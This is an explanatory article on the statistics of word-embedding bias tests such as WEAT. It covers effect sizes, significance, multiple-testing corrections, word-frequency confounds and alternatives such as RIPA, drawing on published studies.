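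Suppose an auditor compares fifty men's names and fifty women's names with one career word, "office", and one family word, "wedding". If the men's names are consistently closer to "office", almost no random split of the names will match the observed gap, and the p-value will be tiny. But the result may be specific to "office". Other career words might show no gap or the opposite one, and adding more names would lower the p-value without making the conclusion about careers more reliable. Using eight career words reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because every split uses the same eight.

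Psychologists call this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, a name that goes back to a 1973 article by Herbert Clark. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each result tells us only about the words that were picked, not about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people wouldn't help, because the words would stay the same.

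Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that tests which allow for only one source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

Language models are prone to the same problem. Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count how often one item appeared in a list of 20. It was right in 48.2% of 500 trials when the items were "mango" and "peach", and in 29.6% when they were "airedale" and "aspidistra". Rewording the question about mangoes raised the first figure to 76.2%. The margin of error from 500 trials is only about 4 percentage points, so an experimenter who used only one pair of words and one wording would have been far too sure of the result.

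For WEAT, an additional check that takes little computation is the version described in the 2017 text, which shuffles the attribute words. If the result is significant when the names are shuffled but not when the career and family words are, differences among those attribute words would often produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. This check treats the names as fixed, so it complements the usual test but doesn't replace it.

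A crossed random-effects model treats the target words and the attribute words as two samples and estimates how much each contributes to the variation in the cosines. Researchers already recommend such models for experiments on chat models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a template that treats both test items and separate sessions as random effects. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses a similar model to separate the effect of a prompt from the randomness of single answers. An auditor could fit the same kind of model to a table of cosines with one row for each pair of target and attribute words.

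### A hierarchical Bayesian alternative

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose to drop the single number and model every distance between a target word and an attribute word. They use cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, so unrelated words are at a distance of about 1. Each attribute word falls into one of four categories relative to a given target word:

- it belongs to the stereotype about that word's group (for "muslim", a word such as "violent");
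- it belongs to a stereotype about another group (such as "greedy", from the list of stereotypes about Jews);
- it is neutral ("ballpark", "hamburger", "clock");
- it relates to people but to no stereotype ("breakfast", "walk", "visitor").

The neutral and human-related words are controls, which WEAT lacks. A WEAT result shows that men's names are closer to career words than women's names are, relative to family words, but not whether any career or family word is closer to the names than "hamburger" is.

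The model gives each target word four average distances, one per category. It is hierarchical because it assumes that the averages for individual words scatter around an overall average for the category, which it estimates at the same time. If a word has little data, its estimated average is pulled towards the overall average, which limits the influence of a few odd distances. A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data are considered. Here the prior for each overall average is normal, with a mean of 1 (no association) and a standard deviation of 0.3, which is wide enough to allow strong associations. The output for each average is the narrowest range that contains 89% of the probability.

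Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak applied the model to three embeddings, trained on Google News, web text (GloVe) and Reddit, using word lists for religion, race and gender as well as two of the 2017 tests. The ranges were wide, and they conclude that such short lists usually give no strong reason to claim a systematic bias. Words from a religion's own stereotype were not systematically closer to it than words from stereotypes about other religions. In the Reddit embedding, gendered words such as "he" and "aunt" were at a distance of about 0.6 from stereotypical occupations and about 0.9 from the controls. But "he" and similar words were about as close to the female occupations as to the male ones, so the strong association was with occupations in general.

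Results for single words can differ considerably from the overall averages. Before fitting their model, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak plotted the raw distances for two religious words. The words closest to "muslim" tended to come from the stereotype about Muslims, while those closest to "priest" were human-related words, with no clear pattern among the stereotypes. The model also estimates distances for each target word, and for some words another group's stereotype was slightly closer than the matching one. After a procedure meant to remove bias from the Reddit embedding, the overall averages for religion moved closer together but the pattern for "muslim" did not change, so an average over all the religious words would have made the procedure look successful.

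The conclusion that there is little evidence of bias needs some caution. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judge differences by whether the ranges for two categories overlap, a method they call crude. Two ranges can overlap even when the difference between the averages is clearly not zero, so the method misses some real differences. The model also has no term for individual attribute words, so it treats the distances from "greedy" to fifteen religious words as fifteen independent observations, although all fifteen depend on the same vector for "greedy". A crossed model would fix this, and with the control words added it would be better than both WEAT and the published Bayesian version.

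### Correcting for many tests

Audits rarely involve just one test. Ono and colleagues ran the ten tests from 2017 on seven models, for a total of 70 results. At the 5% level, 70 tests with no real associations would give 3.5 significant results on average, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 97%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 70 tests at the 0.05 level, a p-value would have to be below 0.05/70, or about 0.0007. The Holm–Bonferroni method gives the same protection against false positives and can detect more effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/70, the next with 0.05/69, and so on, until one is not below its threshold. That p-value and all larger ones count as not significant.

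Short word lists make significance hard to reach under either correction method. The 2017 test of mental and physical diseases has six words per set, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/924, or 0.0011. That is too high to be significant under a Bonferroni correction for 70 tests, however strong the association. Under Holm–Bonferroni, the test could be significant only if at least 24 other tests were significant first.

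May and colleagues applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction at the 1% level across all their tests and models, including those reported only in a supplement. The career test on single names gave effect sizes of 1.81, 1.78 and 1.84 for three of the models, but all three results lost significance after the correction. The flowers and insects test gave an effect size of only 1.24 for one of those models and remained significant, because it has 25 words per set instead of eight. Significance after a correction therefore depends partly on the number of words per set, so the significant results aren't necessarily the strongest associations.

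P-values of zero are also a problem when correcting for multiple tests, because they stay significant after any correction. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero. The formula (b + 1)/(m + 1) never gives zero, but the number of random splits, m, has to be large enough for a real association to pass the corrected threshold. A Bonferroni correction over 70 tests at the 5% level needs at least 1,399 splits per test, and 100,000 would be ample.

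The correction for multiple testing has to cover every test the auditor ran, including those on discarded word lists and on models left out of the final report. Ono and colleagues found that over 30% of the 70 results gained or lost significance after they transformed the vectors to reduce anisotropy (the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions). A p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as such a change even though the association has hardly changed, so it is better to compare the effect sizes before and after.

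## Reading the size of the number

Comparing effect sizes is useful only if the reader knows what a given value means, and most readers rely on Cohen's labels. By those labels, all ten of the 2017 GloVe results are large, since the lowest is 1.06. Some recent papers also treat the value as an amount of bias. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes a project to generate training text in Indian languages, ran WEAT on a million Hindi samples in each of several styles, such as textbook and blog post. It states that "a larger effect size indicates stronger bias embedded in the representation". *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) similarly states that "larger effect sizes imply a more biased word embedding".

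Both ways of reading the number can mislead, for reasons that come from the formula and the word lists.

### What Cohen's labels were for

Cohen devised the labels for planning experiments. The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the effect, and researchers often have little idea what size to expect. According to Cohen's primer, a study that compares two groups at the two-sided 5% level needs 393 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, 64 for a medium one and 26 for a large one. Cohen recommended the labels only when the researcher had no better basis for an estimate.

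The values for a small, medium and large d reflect what psychologists usually find. Later surveys showed that a medium d is close to the average effect in several fields, so a "large" effect is large for research on human behaviour. Nobody has set labels for WEAT based on typical WEAT results. The median of the ten GloVe results from 2017 is about 1.4. Ten tests on one embedding are too few to define a new scale, but on this evidence a WEAT value of 0.8 would be unusually low.

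The labels also depend on the measure of effect size. For a correlation, Cohen calls 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. With target sets of equal size and the population standard deviation, a WEAT effect size is twice the corresponding correlation, so these labels would begin at WEAT values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A WEAT value of 0.9 is therefore large if the auditor reads it as a d, but medium if the auditor converts it to a correlation of 0.45.

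### A compressed scale

The table converts WEAT effect sizes, which cannot exceed 2, into Cohen's d, which has no upper limit. The conversion assumes sets of equal size and population standard deviations. The last column also assumes that the scores in each group are normally distributed.

| WEAT effect size | Cohen's d | Share of variance between the groups | Chance that a random X word outscores a random Y word |
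|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 6% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.87 | 16% | 73% |
| 1.2 | 1.50 | 36% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 2.27 | 56% | 95% |
| 1.81 | 4.25 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 1.9 | 6.08 | 90% | over 99.99% |

WEAT values and d nearly agree up to about 0.8, so compression has little effect on where the label "large" begins. Compression matters more for higher values, where most published WEAT results lie. Raising a WEAT value from 1.5 to 1.81 nearly doubles d, while the same increase from 0.2 adds only about 0.3 to d. A bias-reduction method that lowers a WEAT value from 1.9 to 1.5 cuts that value by a fifth but cuts d by more than 60%.

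A d of 4.25 would be extraordinary in research on people. On an IQ scale, it would be a 64-point gap between two group averages. Sixteen first names can produce a value this large because each name's score is an average over many cosines, and averages vary little. The published 1.81 for careers used the sample standard deviation, which is why the Cohen's d given for it above is 4.9.

### Separation is not strength

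The effect size is relative to the spread of the scores, so it measures how cleanly two lists of words separate, not how strong the association is.

Two tests can have nearly the same effect size even when the raw difference in mean cosine is smaller in one than in the other. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) reran the ten 2017 tests on GloVe and reported the mean cosines behind each result. The effect size is 1.50 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for one of the tests on European-American and African-American names. The raw difference is about 0.09 for flowers and insects and about 0.04 for the names, though rounding in the printed means could shift each difference by up to 0.02. The effect sizes are nearly equal because the scores for the names also vary less.

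GPT-2 Base, a small text-generating model from 2019, is a more extreme example. Its effect size is −1.20 in the test of mental and physical diseases against words for "temporary" and "permanent", which is statistically significant and large by Cohen's labels. But all four mean cosines are 0.98 or 0.99, because the model's vectors nearly all point the same way. Wolfe and colleagues advise against relying on effect sizes from such a model.

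An association may be harmful even when the raw difference is small. A system built on the vectors might amplify a difference of 0.02 or ignore one of 0.2, and the cosines alone don't show which will happen. But a reader who sees only "1.49, a large effect" will probably imagine a wide gap between the groups, and the raw difference corrects that impression.

### Longer attribute lists raise the value

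Suppose the true raw difference between two groups of names is 0.02, and names within a group differ only because each cosine contains independent random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, the spread that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found among neutral words.

An association score is the mean of n cosines minus the mean of n others, so its noise has a standard deviation of

0.08 × √(2/n)

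With eight words in each attribute set this is 0.04, and with twenty-five it is 0.0226. The denominator of the effect size combines this scatter with half the raw difference, 0.01:

eight attribute words per set: 0.02 / √(0.04² + 0.01²) = 0.49

twenty-five attribute words per set: 0.02 / √(0.0226² + 0.01²) = 0.81

The association is the same in both cases, but the label changes from just short of medium to large. The value would be 1.32 with a hundred words per set, and it would approach 2 as the lists grew longer.

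Real names also differ from one another in ways that averaging can't remove. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.02, the two values become 0.44 and 0.63, and the effect size can't exceed 0.89 however long the list is. The increase is smaller than before but still large enough to confuse a comparison between two audits.

The 2017 tests include a similar case. The same names have an effect size of 1.49 when tested with lists of twenty-five pleasant and twenty-five unpleasant words, and 1.28 with lists of eight. But the raw difference, calculated from rounded cosines, is if anything larger with the short lists, at about 0.06 compared with 0.04 for the long ones. The lists differ in content as well as length, so this is only an illustration.

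Longer attribute lists are still better because they make the estimate of each name's association more precise. They also make the raw difference more precise, without increasing it on average. An auditor who wants to compare effect sizes should use the same attribute lists every time.

### Short target lists make every significant result large

With few target words, only a high effect size can be statistically significant. The table gives the lowest effect size that is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. These values use the population standard deviation and approximate the permutation test with the t distribution.

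| Words in each target set | Lowest significant effect size | Cohen's label |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99 | large |
| 8 | 0.85 | large |
| 16 | 0.59 | medium |
| 25 | 0.47 | small |
| 136 | 0.20 | small |

The slightly lower thresholds in the previous section, such as 0.82 for eight words, are for the sample standard deviation.

An auditor who uses eight names per group and reports only significant results will report only large effects, because smaller ones don't reach significance with lists that short. Calling the reported effects "large" therefore gives readers no further information. Detecting a WEAT value of 0.2 takes about 136 words per set, far more than in the tests discussed so far.

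Selecting for significance also exaggerates the effect. If the association scores of two large pools of words differ by a true Cohen's d of 0.5, and an auditor draws eight words from each pool, about a quarter of such draws will give a significant result. Each significant draw has a d of at least 0.88, which overstates the true difference by three-quarters or more. The auditor is likely to leave out the other draws, many of which are closer to the true value.

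The recruitment audit by Kitahara and Yamaguchi compared 20 postings in competitive language with 20 in cooperative language, using the eight-word male and female lists from 2017. With 20 items per set, the smallest significant effect size is about 0.53. The audit's effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 are well above that, so filtering for significance doesn't explain them on its own. Still, any significant result with sets of this size would be labeled at least "medium".

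### One value, several patterns

A WEAT effect size compares two groups, so it can't show what either group is like alone. Wolfe and colleagues designed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), which reports results at three levels, to recover that information.

1. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size.
2. Level 2 gives each target group its own effect size. It averages each attribute word's cosines over the whole group, subtracts the mean for B from the mean for A, and divides by the standard deviation over all the attribute words. This is the WEFAT calculation with a group in place of a single word. Its p-value comes from shuffling the attribute words.
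3. Level 3 gives the four mean cosines, one for each pairing of a target set with an attribute set, and their standard deviations.

The table shows four of the GloVe tests. An asterisk marks a significant result.

| Target sets X / Y | Attribute sets A / B | Level 1 | Level 2, X | Level 2, Y | Mean cosines of X with A, B | Mean cosines of Y with A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.53* | 1.15* | −0.59* | 0.11, 0.05 | 0.12, 0.16 |
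| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.02 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.23 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.23, 0.24 |

Instruments are closer to pleasant words and weapons to unpleasant ones, as most people would expect from a large WEAT value. The test of young and old people's names also has a large positive value, 1.21, but both groups of names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. It would be wrong to conclude from this value that GloVe links old people's names with unpleasantness.

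In the career test, most of the effect comes from the women's names, which are much closer to family words than to career words. The men's names are about equally close to both. For mathematics and the arts, neither group leans significantly either way. Arts words are closer to male words (cosine 0.23) than mathematics words are (0.10). The effect size is still positive because mathematics words are slightly closer to male words than to female words, while arts words are slightly closer to female words.

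Each of the two target groups can lean towards A, towards B or towards neither, which makes nine possible patterns. Five of them occur among the ten GloVe tests, even though all ten have large, significant effect sizes at Level 1. The two groups lean in opposite directions only in the tests of flowers and insects and of instruments and weapons, and not in any of the tests on social groups.

These patterns also need care because they depend on significance. A group counts as leaning towards an attribute if its Level 2 value is significant and above 0.2, Cohen's threshold for a small effect. With eight attribute words per set, a value has to be about 0.85 to be significant, so the 0.2 threshold has no effect. Because their attribute lists differ in length, flowers count as leaning towards pleasant with a Level 2 value of 0.60 (twenty-five words per set), while African-American names in one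 of the tests on names count as leaning towards neither attribute with a value of 0.63 (eight words per set).

The same problem affects the paper's historical example. Wolfe and colleagues ran the test of mathematics and arts words on embeddings trained separately on books from each decade. The Level 1 effect size fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. The pattern stayed the same, with neither group leaning significantly towards male or female words, so they conclude that the underlying bias had not changed. But with only eight attribute words per set, a group's association could shift considerably without becoming significant. The mean cosines for each decade would be better evidence than the pattern.

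### Comparing models, and what a zero means

Schröder and colleagues set two formal requirements for a bias score that is meant to measure amounts of bias and not only detect it.

- *Comparability*: for a given number of target words, the highest and lowest possible scores are the same whatever the attribute vectors are. Otherwise a score of 0.3 could be near the maximum in one model and far from it in another.
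- *Trustworthiness*: the score takes its "no bias" value only if every target word is equally similar to all the attribute sets. Otherwise a model could pass the test while individual words remained biased.

Neither of WEAT's two scores meets both requirements, trustworthiness and comparability. The association score of a single word is trustworthy because it is zero exactly when the word is equally similar to A and B on average, but its maximum depends on the attribute vectors, so it isn't comparable. The effect size has the same limits in every model, which makes it comparable, but it isn't trustworthy because opposite associations within a target set can cancel out.

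Scores that meet the comparability requirement have the same endpoints, but their middle values can still mean different things. Schröder and colleagues treat shared endpoints as necessary but not sufficient for comparability. They give an example from DistilBERT, a compact language model, in which they computed association scores for two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles. The male and female titles were more clearly separated in the smaller selection, but the effect size was lower.

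Two invented examples show how this can happen. Suppose the words in X score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and those in Y score −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9. Every X word scores higher than every Y word, and the effect size is 1.67. Now suppose each set has ten words. Nine X words score 0.5 and one scores −0.1, while nine Y words score −0.5 and one scores 0.1. The two sets' scores overlap, but the effect size is higher, at 1.85, because most of the scores within each set are identical.

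Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm a bias but not quantify it, though they say a large difference between two effect sizes can still be informative. In a second model, GPT, male and female titles had similarly distributed scores, and the effect sizes were appropriately low.

*The SAME score* (2022), which proposes an alternative measure, argues that a high effect size is a certain sign of bias but a low one means little. The second claim is right, because WEAT only tests the grouping that the tester chose and so misses a bias that the groups share. For example, if a model placed every job title closer to male words by similar amounts, the effect size could be close to zero.

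The first half depends on a very broad definition of bias. Schröder and colleagues count a word as biased if its average similarity to one attribute set exceeds its average similarity to another by any amount. Two averages of cosines are almost never equal, so by this definition nearly every word in every model is biased. A high effect size then shows only that some difference exists and that it follows the tester's grouping. Schröder and colleagues add that a difference can be harmful only if the word ought to be neutral. "Nurse" ought to be neutral, for example, whereas "aunt" refers to a woman by definition.

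### The case for a standardised value

Despite these problems, Cohen's advice gives some reason to report the effect size along with the raw difference. In *Things I Have Learned (So Far)*, Cohen (1990) calls raw differences excellent measures of effect size when readers understand the units well, as they do with dollars or months of survival, but recommends a standardised difference or a correlation when they don't. Few readers know how large a cosine difference of 0.02 is, so this second recommendation applies to cosines.

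The same paper shows how much familiar units help in judging the size of an effect. A newspaper had reported a "definite link" between height and test scores among nearly 14,000 children, but the correlation was about 0.11. Cohen calculated that, if height caused intelligence, a child would have to grow 3.5 feet taller to gain 30 IQ points. No similar conversion exists for cosines, because nobody knows how much a difference of 0.02 changes what a system does.

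Standardising also lets researchers combine studies. In a meta-analysis, they collect the effect sizes from many studies of the same question, estimate an average, and examine whether the results vary with features of the studies. Cohen welcomed this as a replacement for counting how many studies had found a significant result. Standardising is useful for association tests because raw differences from two models may be on different scales, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

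WEAT effect sizes depend on the word lists, so a meta-analysis of them is most convincing when every study used the same target and attribute words, as when one test is run on many corpora. The studies should also have used the same kind of standard deviation. The analyst should first convert the values to Cohen's d or to correlations, because the standard formulas for weighting studies apply to those measures and not to a value that can't exceed 2.

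### What to report beside the effect size

An audit should report the raw difference and the four mean cosines first. These fit on one line and show which group is responsible for the result. The audit should also state the number of target and attribute words, since both influence the effect size.

The second addition is a confidence interval, which Cohen considered far more informative than a p-value. He thought an 80% interval was often more useful than the usual 95%. For mathematics and arts in GloVe, the raw difference is 0.025. If we treat the sixteen target words as random samples from two larger groups, the 95% interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.047. The corresponding interval for the effect size of 1.09 runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.5. In Cohen's terms, the true value could be anywhere from less than small to far beyond large, so the size label is almost uninformative here.

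That interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of target words. It treats the attribute words as fixed and the vectors as exact. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) calculates how much the WEAT effect size changes when any one word vector changes slightly, and uses this to translate uncertainty about the vectors into uncertainty about the effect size. Auditors should state which of these sources of uncertainty their interval includes.

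Third, the audit should list or plot the association score of every target word, because means and correlations are sensitive to single odd values. Cohen gives the example of a published set of heights and weights for 25 people. The correlation was 0.83, but it would have been −0.26 if somebody had accidentally swapped one person's height and weight. WEAT lists often have fewer than 25 words, and a name that is also an ordinary word can have a score unlike all the others, which is obvious in a plot but not from the effect size.

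Some audits combine size and significance in a fixed rule. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) studies models that fill in missing words, and reports a raw bias score, its significance and an effect size for each comparison. It calls a result unbiased if it isn't significant, or if group membership explains less than 1% of the variance. Reporting all three numbers is good practice, and the 1% limit, which would correspond to an effect size of 0.2 in a WEAT, prevents a trivial difference from counting as bias merely because the sample is large. But calling a result unbiased because it isn't significant would be a mistake in a WEAT, where an effect size of 0.8 can be nonsignificant with eight words per set.

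The last addition is control words, which show what cosines look like where no stereotype is involved. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak show why they are needed, using a related measure, mean average cosine distance (MAC). Earlier researchers had obtained a MAC of 0.859 for religious words and stereotypes in the Reddit embedding. They treated this as bias because they expected unrelated words to be at a distance of 1. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak plotted the same religious words against neutral words and words about everyday human activity. Many of these controls had a similarity to the religious words of about 0.14 or more, the level that had been taken as a sign of bias. An auditor can run the same check in a WEAT by reporting each target group's mean cosine with a list of neutral words alongside the four mean cosines.

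## Choosing the words

An auditor's choice of words can create, hide or reverse an association. The least visible cause is word frequency. If the words in one attribute set are more common than those in the other, a target word equally related in meaning to both sets can still get an association score far from zero.

### How frequency gets into the score

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* proves this for the simplest case, with one target word w and one attribute word on each side, a and b. The proof covers embedding methods such as GloVe and the skip-gram version of word2vec, which learns vectors by predicting a word's neighbours. These methods in effect compress a large table of co-occurrence statistics, with one entry M(w, a) for each pair of words.

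1. The paper calls w unbiased if M(w, a) = M(w, b). For skip-gram, this means that w is as likely to appear near an occurrence of a as near an occurrence of b.
2. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, each entry is a fixed multiple of the inner product of two word vectors (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). An unbiased w therefore has the same inner product with a as with b.
3. Cosine similarity divides each inner product by the lengths of both vectors. The length of w affects both cosines equally, but the lengths of a and b each affect only one.
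4. The squared length of a word's vector is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency. If a and b differ in frequency, their vectors differ in length, so the two cosines differ and the association score isn't zero.

Suppose w has length 3, a has length 4, b has length 5, and both inner products are 6. Then

s(w) = 6/(3 × 4) − 6/(3 × 5) = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

although w is unbiased by the paper's definition. (The paper says that the score is zero only if a and b are equally frequent. It is also zero if both inner products are.)

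A WEAT compares two groups of target words, so an error that is the same for every word cancels out. This error usually doesn't, because it depends on the word's cosine with a. An unbiased word's score equals that cosine multiplied by 1 minus the ratio of the lengths of a and b, which in the example is a fifth of the cosine. If the words in X have cosines of about 0.5 with a, and those in Y about 0.1, the raw difference is about 0.08 even though all the words are unbiased. If the scores also vary little within each group, the effect size will be close to 2.

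The paper concludes that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but the proposition supports only a weaker claim, because a frequency gap can also hide a real association. If the inner product with b were 7.5 instead of 6, w would be more strongly associated with b in the text, but both cosines would be 0.5 and the score would be zero.

The assumptions are strong. No embedding with 300 numbers per word reproduces its table perfectly, and differences in length can partly average out when each side has several attribute words. The link between length and frequency also varies. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, replaced a word such as "cat" throughout Wikipedia with artificial words that had the same contexts but different frequencies. In CBOW, the other version of word2vec, more frequent artificial words had longer vectors. In skip-gram, according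 to *Zipfian Whitening* (2024), rarer, more informative words have longer vectors.

The proof holds whether the relationship is positive or negative, but the direction of the error depends on which it is. Vector length also depends on more than frequency. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) found in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* that squared length in skip-gram reflects how distinctive a word's neighbours are, even after they removed the effects of frequency. Two equally common attribute words can therefore have vectors of different lengths.

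### Frequency effects in trained embeddings

The paper suggests that the problem often goes unnoticed in gender tests because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent. But in the English Wikipedia, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million, while "man" appears 444,000 times and "woman" 237,000.

Those counts come from *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023), which tested for the effect without assuming perfect reconstruction. The paper gave each word in the vocabulary an association score against eight female and eight male words. In GloVe, common words were closer to the male words on average, and rare words were closer to the female ones. The paper then trained new embeddings on a copy of Wikipedia with all its words randomly shuffled. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys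 its contexts, so no real gender association can survive. Common words were still closer to the male words in both GloVe and skip-gram, and rare words were still closer to the female words in GloVe.

In a companion study, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word appeared 10,000 times instead of about 12 million. The frequency of "she" barely changed, and the remaining sentences used "he" in the same kinds of context as before. In GloVe, once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as male. They found similar shifts for "african" against "european" and for "rich" against "poor".

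### An alternative without cosines

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* proposes to replace the cosine difference with the relational inner product association (RIPA). For one pair of attribute words, the formula is

RIPA of w = inner product of w with (a − b) / length of (a − b)

In the example above, w has an inner product of 6 with both a and b, so its inner product with a − b is zero, and so is its RIPA, whatever the lengths of a and b. With several word pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", the method uses the main direction that the pairs' difference vectors share (their first principal component).

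RIPA also has a clearer meaning than a cosine. For skip-gram, under the same assumptions as the proof, it is proportional to the logarithm of how many times more likely w is to appear near a than near b, so associations in the vectors can be compared with those in the training text. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength of the gender association was 0.125 in Wikipedia and 0.119 in the skip-gram vectors. For 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "architect", it was 0.253 in Wikipedia and 0.450 in the vectors, so the embedding amplified the stereotypes. The Wikipedia values depend on two estimated constants, so the contrast between the two groups of words is more reliable than the exact values.

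RIPA has several limits:

- It needs attribute words in natural pairs. "He" and "she" form one, but the lists of pleasant and unpleasant words don't.
- It doesn't divide by the length of w, so a target word with a longer vector can get a larger value. This brings the target words' own frequencies back into a comparison between groups.
- It has no significance test. The paper argues that vectors alone can't show whether an association is spurious, because that depends on how often the words occurred together in the text.
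- For GloVe, the formula includes extra terms that the model learns for each word, so the value is harder to interpret.

RIPA also corrects only for the lengths of the attribute vectors, but frequency affects direction too. In Wilson and Schakel's experiment, the artificial words' vectors gradually changed direction as frequency fell. The shuffled-text effect remained when Valentini and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with a measure based on the straight-line distance between vectors.

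Another option is to count how often words appear near each other instead of comparing their vectors. Valentini and colleagues took the logarithm of how much more likely a word is to appear near the female words than near the male ones. On shuffled text, this measure did not clearly depend on word frequency, though it was skewed slightly male at all frequencies. However, counting requires the training text and misses associations between words that have similar neighbours but rarely occur together.

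### A regional study of racial bias

A frequency effect can look like evidence that a test works. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) compared WEAT scores for 214 US metropolitan areas with other measures of local racial attitudes. Their data were 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014. They trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from all the areas, then trained a separate copy for each area on 500,000 local tweets. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores.

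For the WEAT, they combined the 2017 study's lists of European-American and African-American names, and its lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. A higher score meant that Black names were closer than White names to unpleasant words. The table shows how strongly this score predicted each outcome, with all variables standardised. Each column after the first uses a different set of controls, and an asterisk marks a significant coefficient.

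| Outcome in the area | No controls | Demographic controls | Black share of population | Relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (race IAT) | 0.23* | 0.22* | 0.12* | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias (self-reported warmth) | 0.23* | 0.14* | 0.16* | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment (survey of White residents) | −0.19* | −0.10* | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action (same survey) | −0.23* | −0.18* | −0.12 | −0.08 |
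| Residential segregation | −0.19* | −0.12* | −0.12 | −0.12 |

No coefficient is significant in the last column, where the analysis accounts for how often Black names occur relative to White ones. This suggests that name frequency explains the mixed results in the other columns. The first two rows and columns alone would probably lead a reader to conclude that WEAT detects regional prejudice, but areas with more racial resentment, more opposition to affirmative action and more segregation had lower anti-Black scores.

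Van Loon and colleagues explain this by two known tendencies. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings place words of similar frequency near each other. In areas with few Black residents, Black names are rare on Twitter, so they end up closer to the negative words regardless of what people write about them.

The paper's claim that name frequency explains every one of the correlations is slightly too strong. The coefficient for implicit bias falls from 0.23 to 0.06, but the one for segregation is −0.12 under all three sets of controls, so name frequency explains it no better than ordinary demographics do. The evidence is still clear enough to support the main warning. That warning also applies to the 2017 tests on names, because lists of equal length can differ in how common their names are.

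### Swapping and resampling the words

Even without a frequency gap, choosing different, equally reasonable words can change the result. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of ten gender pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man". Only about a quarter of the professions leaned toward the same gender with all ten pairs. Changing the pair moved the cosine-based score by at least one standard deviation in 69% of cases.

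RIPA was no more consistent across word pairs than the cosine score. Its inventors expected the choice of pair to make little difference, as long as the pairs have similar difference vectors. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between the pairs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found 0.42 for RIPA and 0.45 for the cosine score. With RIPA, "surgeon" leaned male when the pair was "she" and "he" but female when it was "woman" and "man". The cosine score also changed with the form of the word. With "she" and "he", it leaned male for "surgeon" and female for "surgeons".

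Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, reached a more favourable conclusion about whole lists. They used 23 gender pairs and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items in a list agree. Most lists, including most of the 2017 lists they tried, reached the common minimum of 0.7. But the mathematics list was much less consistent in an embedding trained on a history forum than in one trained on a science forum, where it was consistent.

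The two studies are compatible because alpha rises with the number of items. With 23 pairs, alpha reaches 0.7 when the average correlation between the scores from different pairs is only about 0.09. Scores from single pairs can therefore differ widely while their average is fairly stable, which is a good reason never to rely on one pair.

*Bias Silhouette Analysis* (Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2021) examines how much a result depends on which words from a list the auditor uses. The method starts with a few words from the lists, computes the WEAT effect size, adds more words at random, and repeats until it has used them all. After 100 runs, it plots the highest and lowest values for each number of words. The area between these curves is the "silhouette". A robustness score of 1 means the curves coincide, and 0 means they span the whole possible range.

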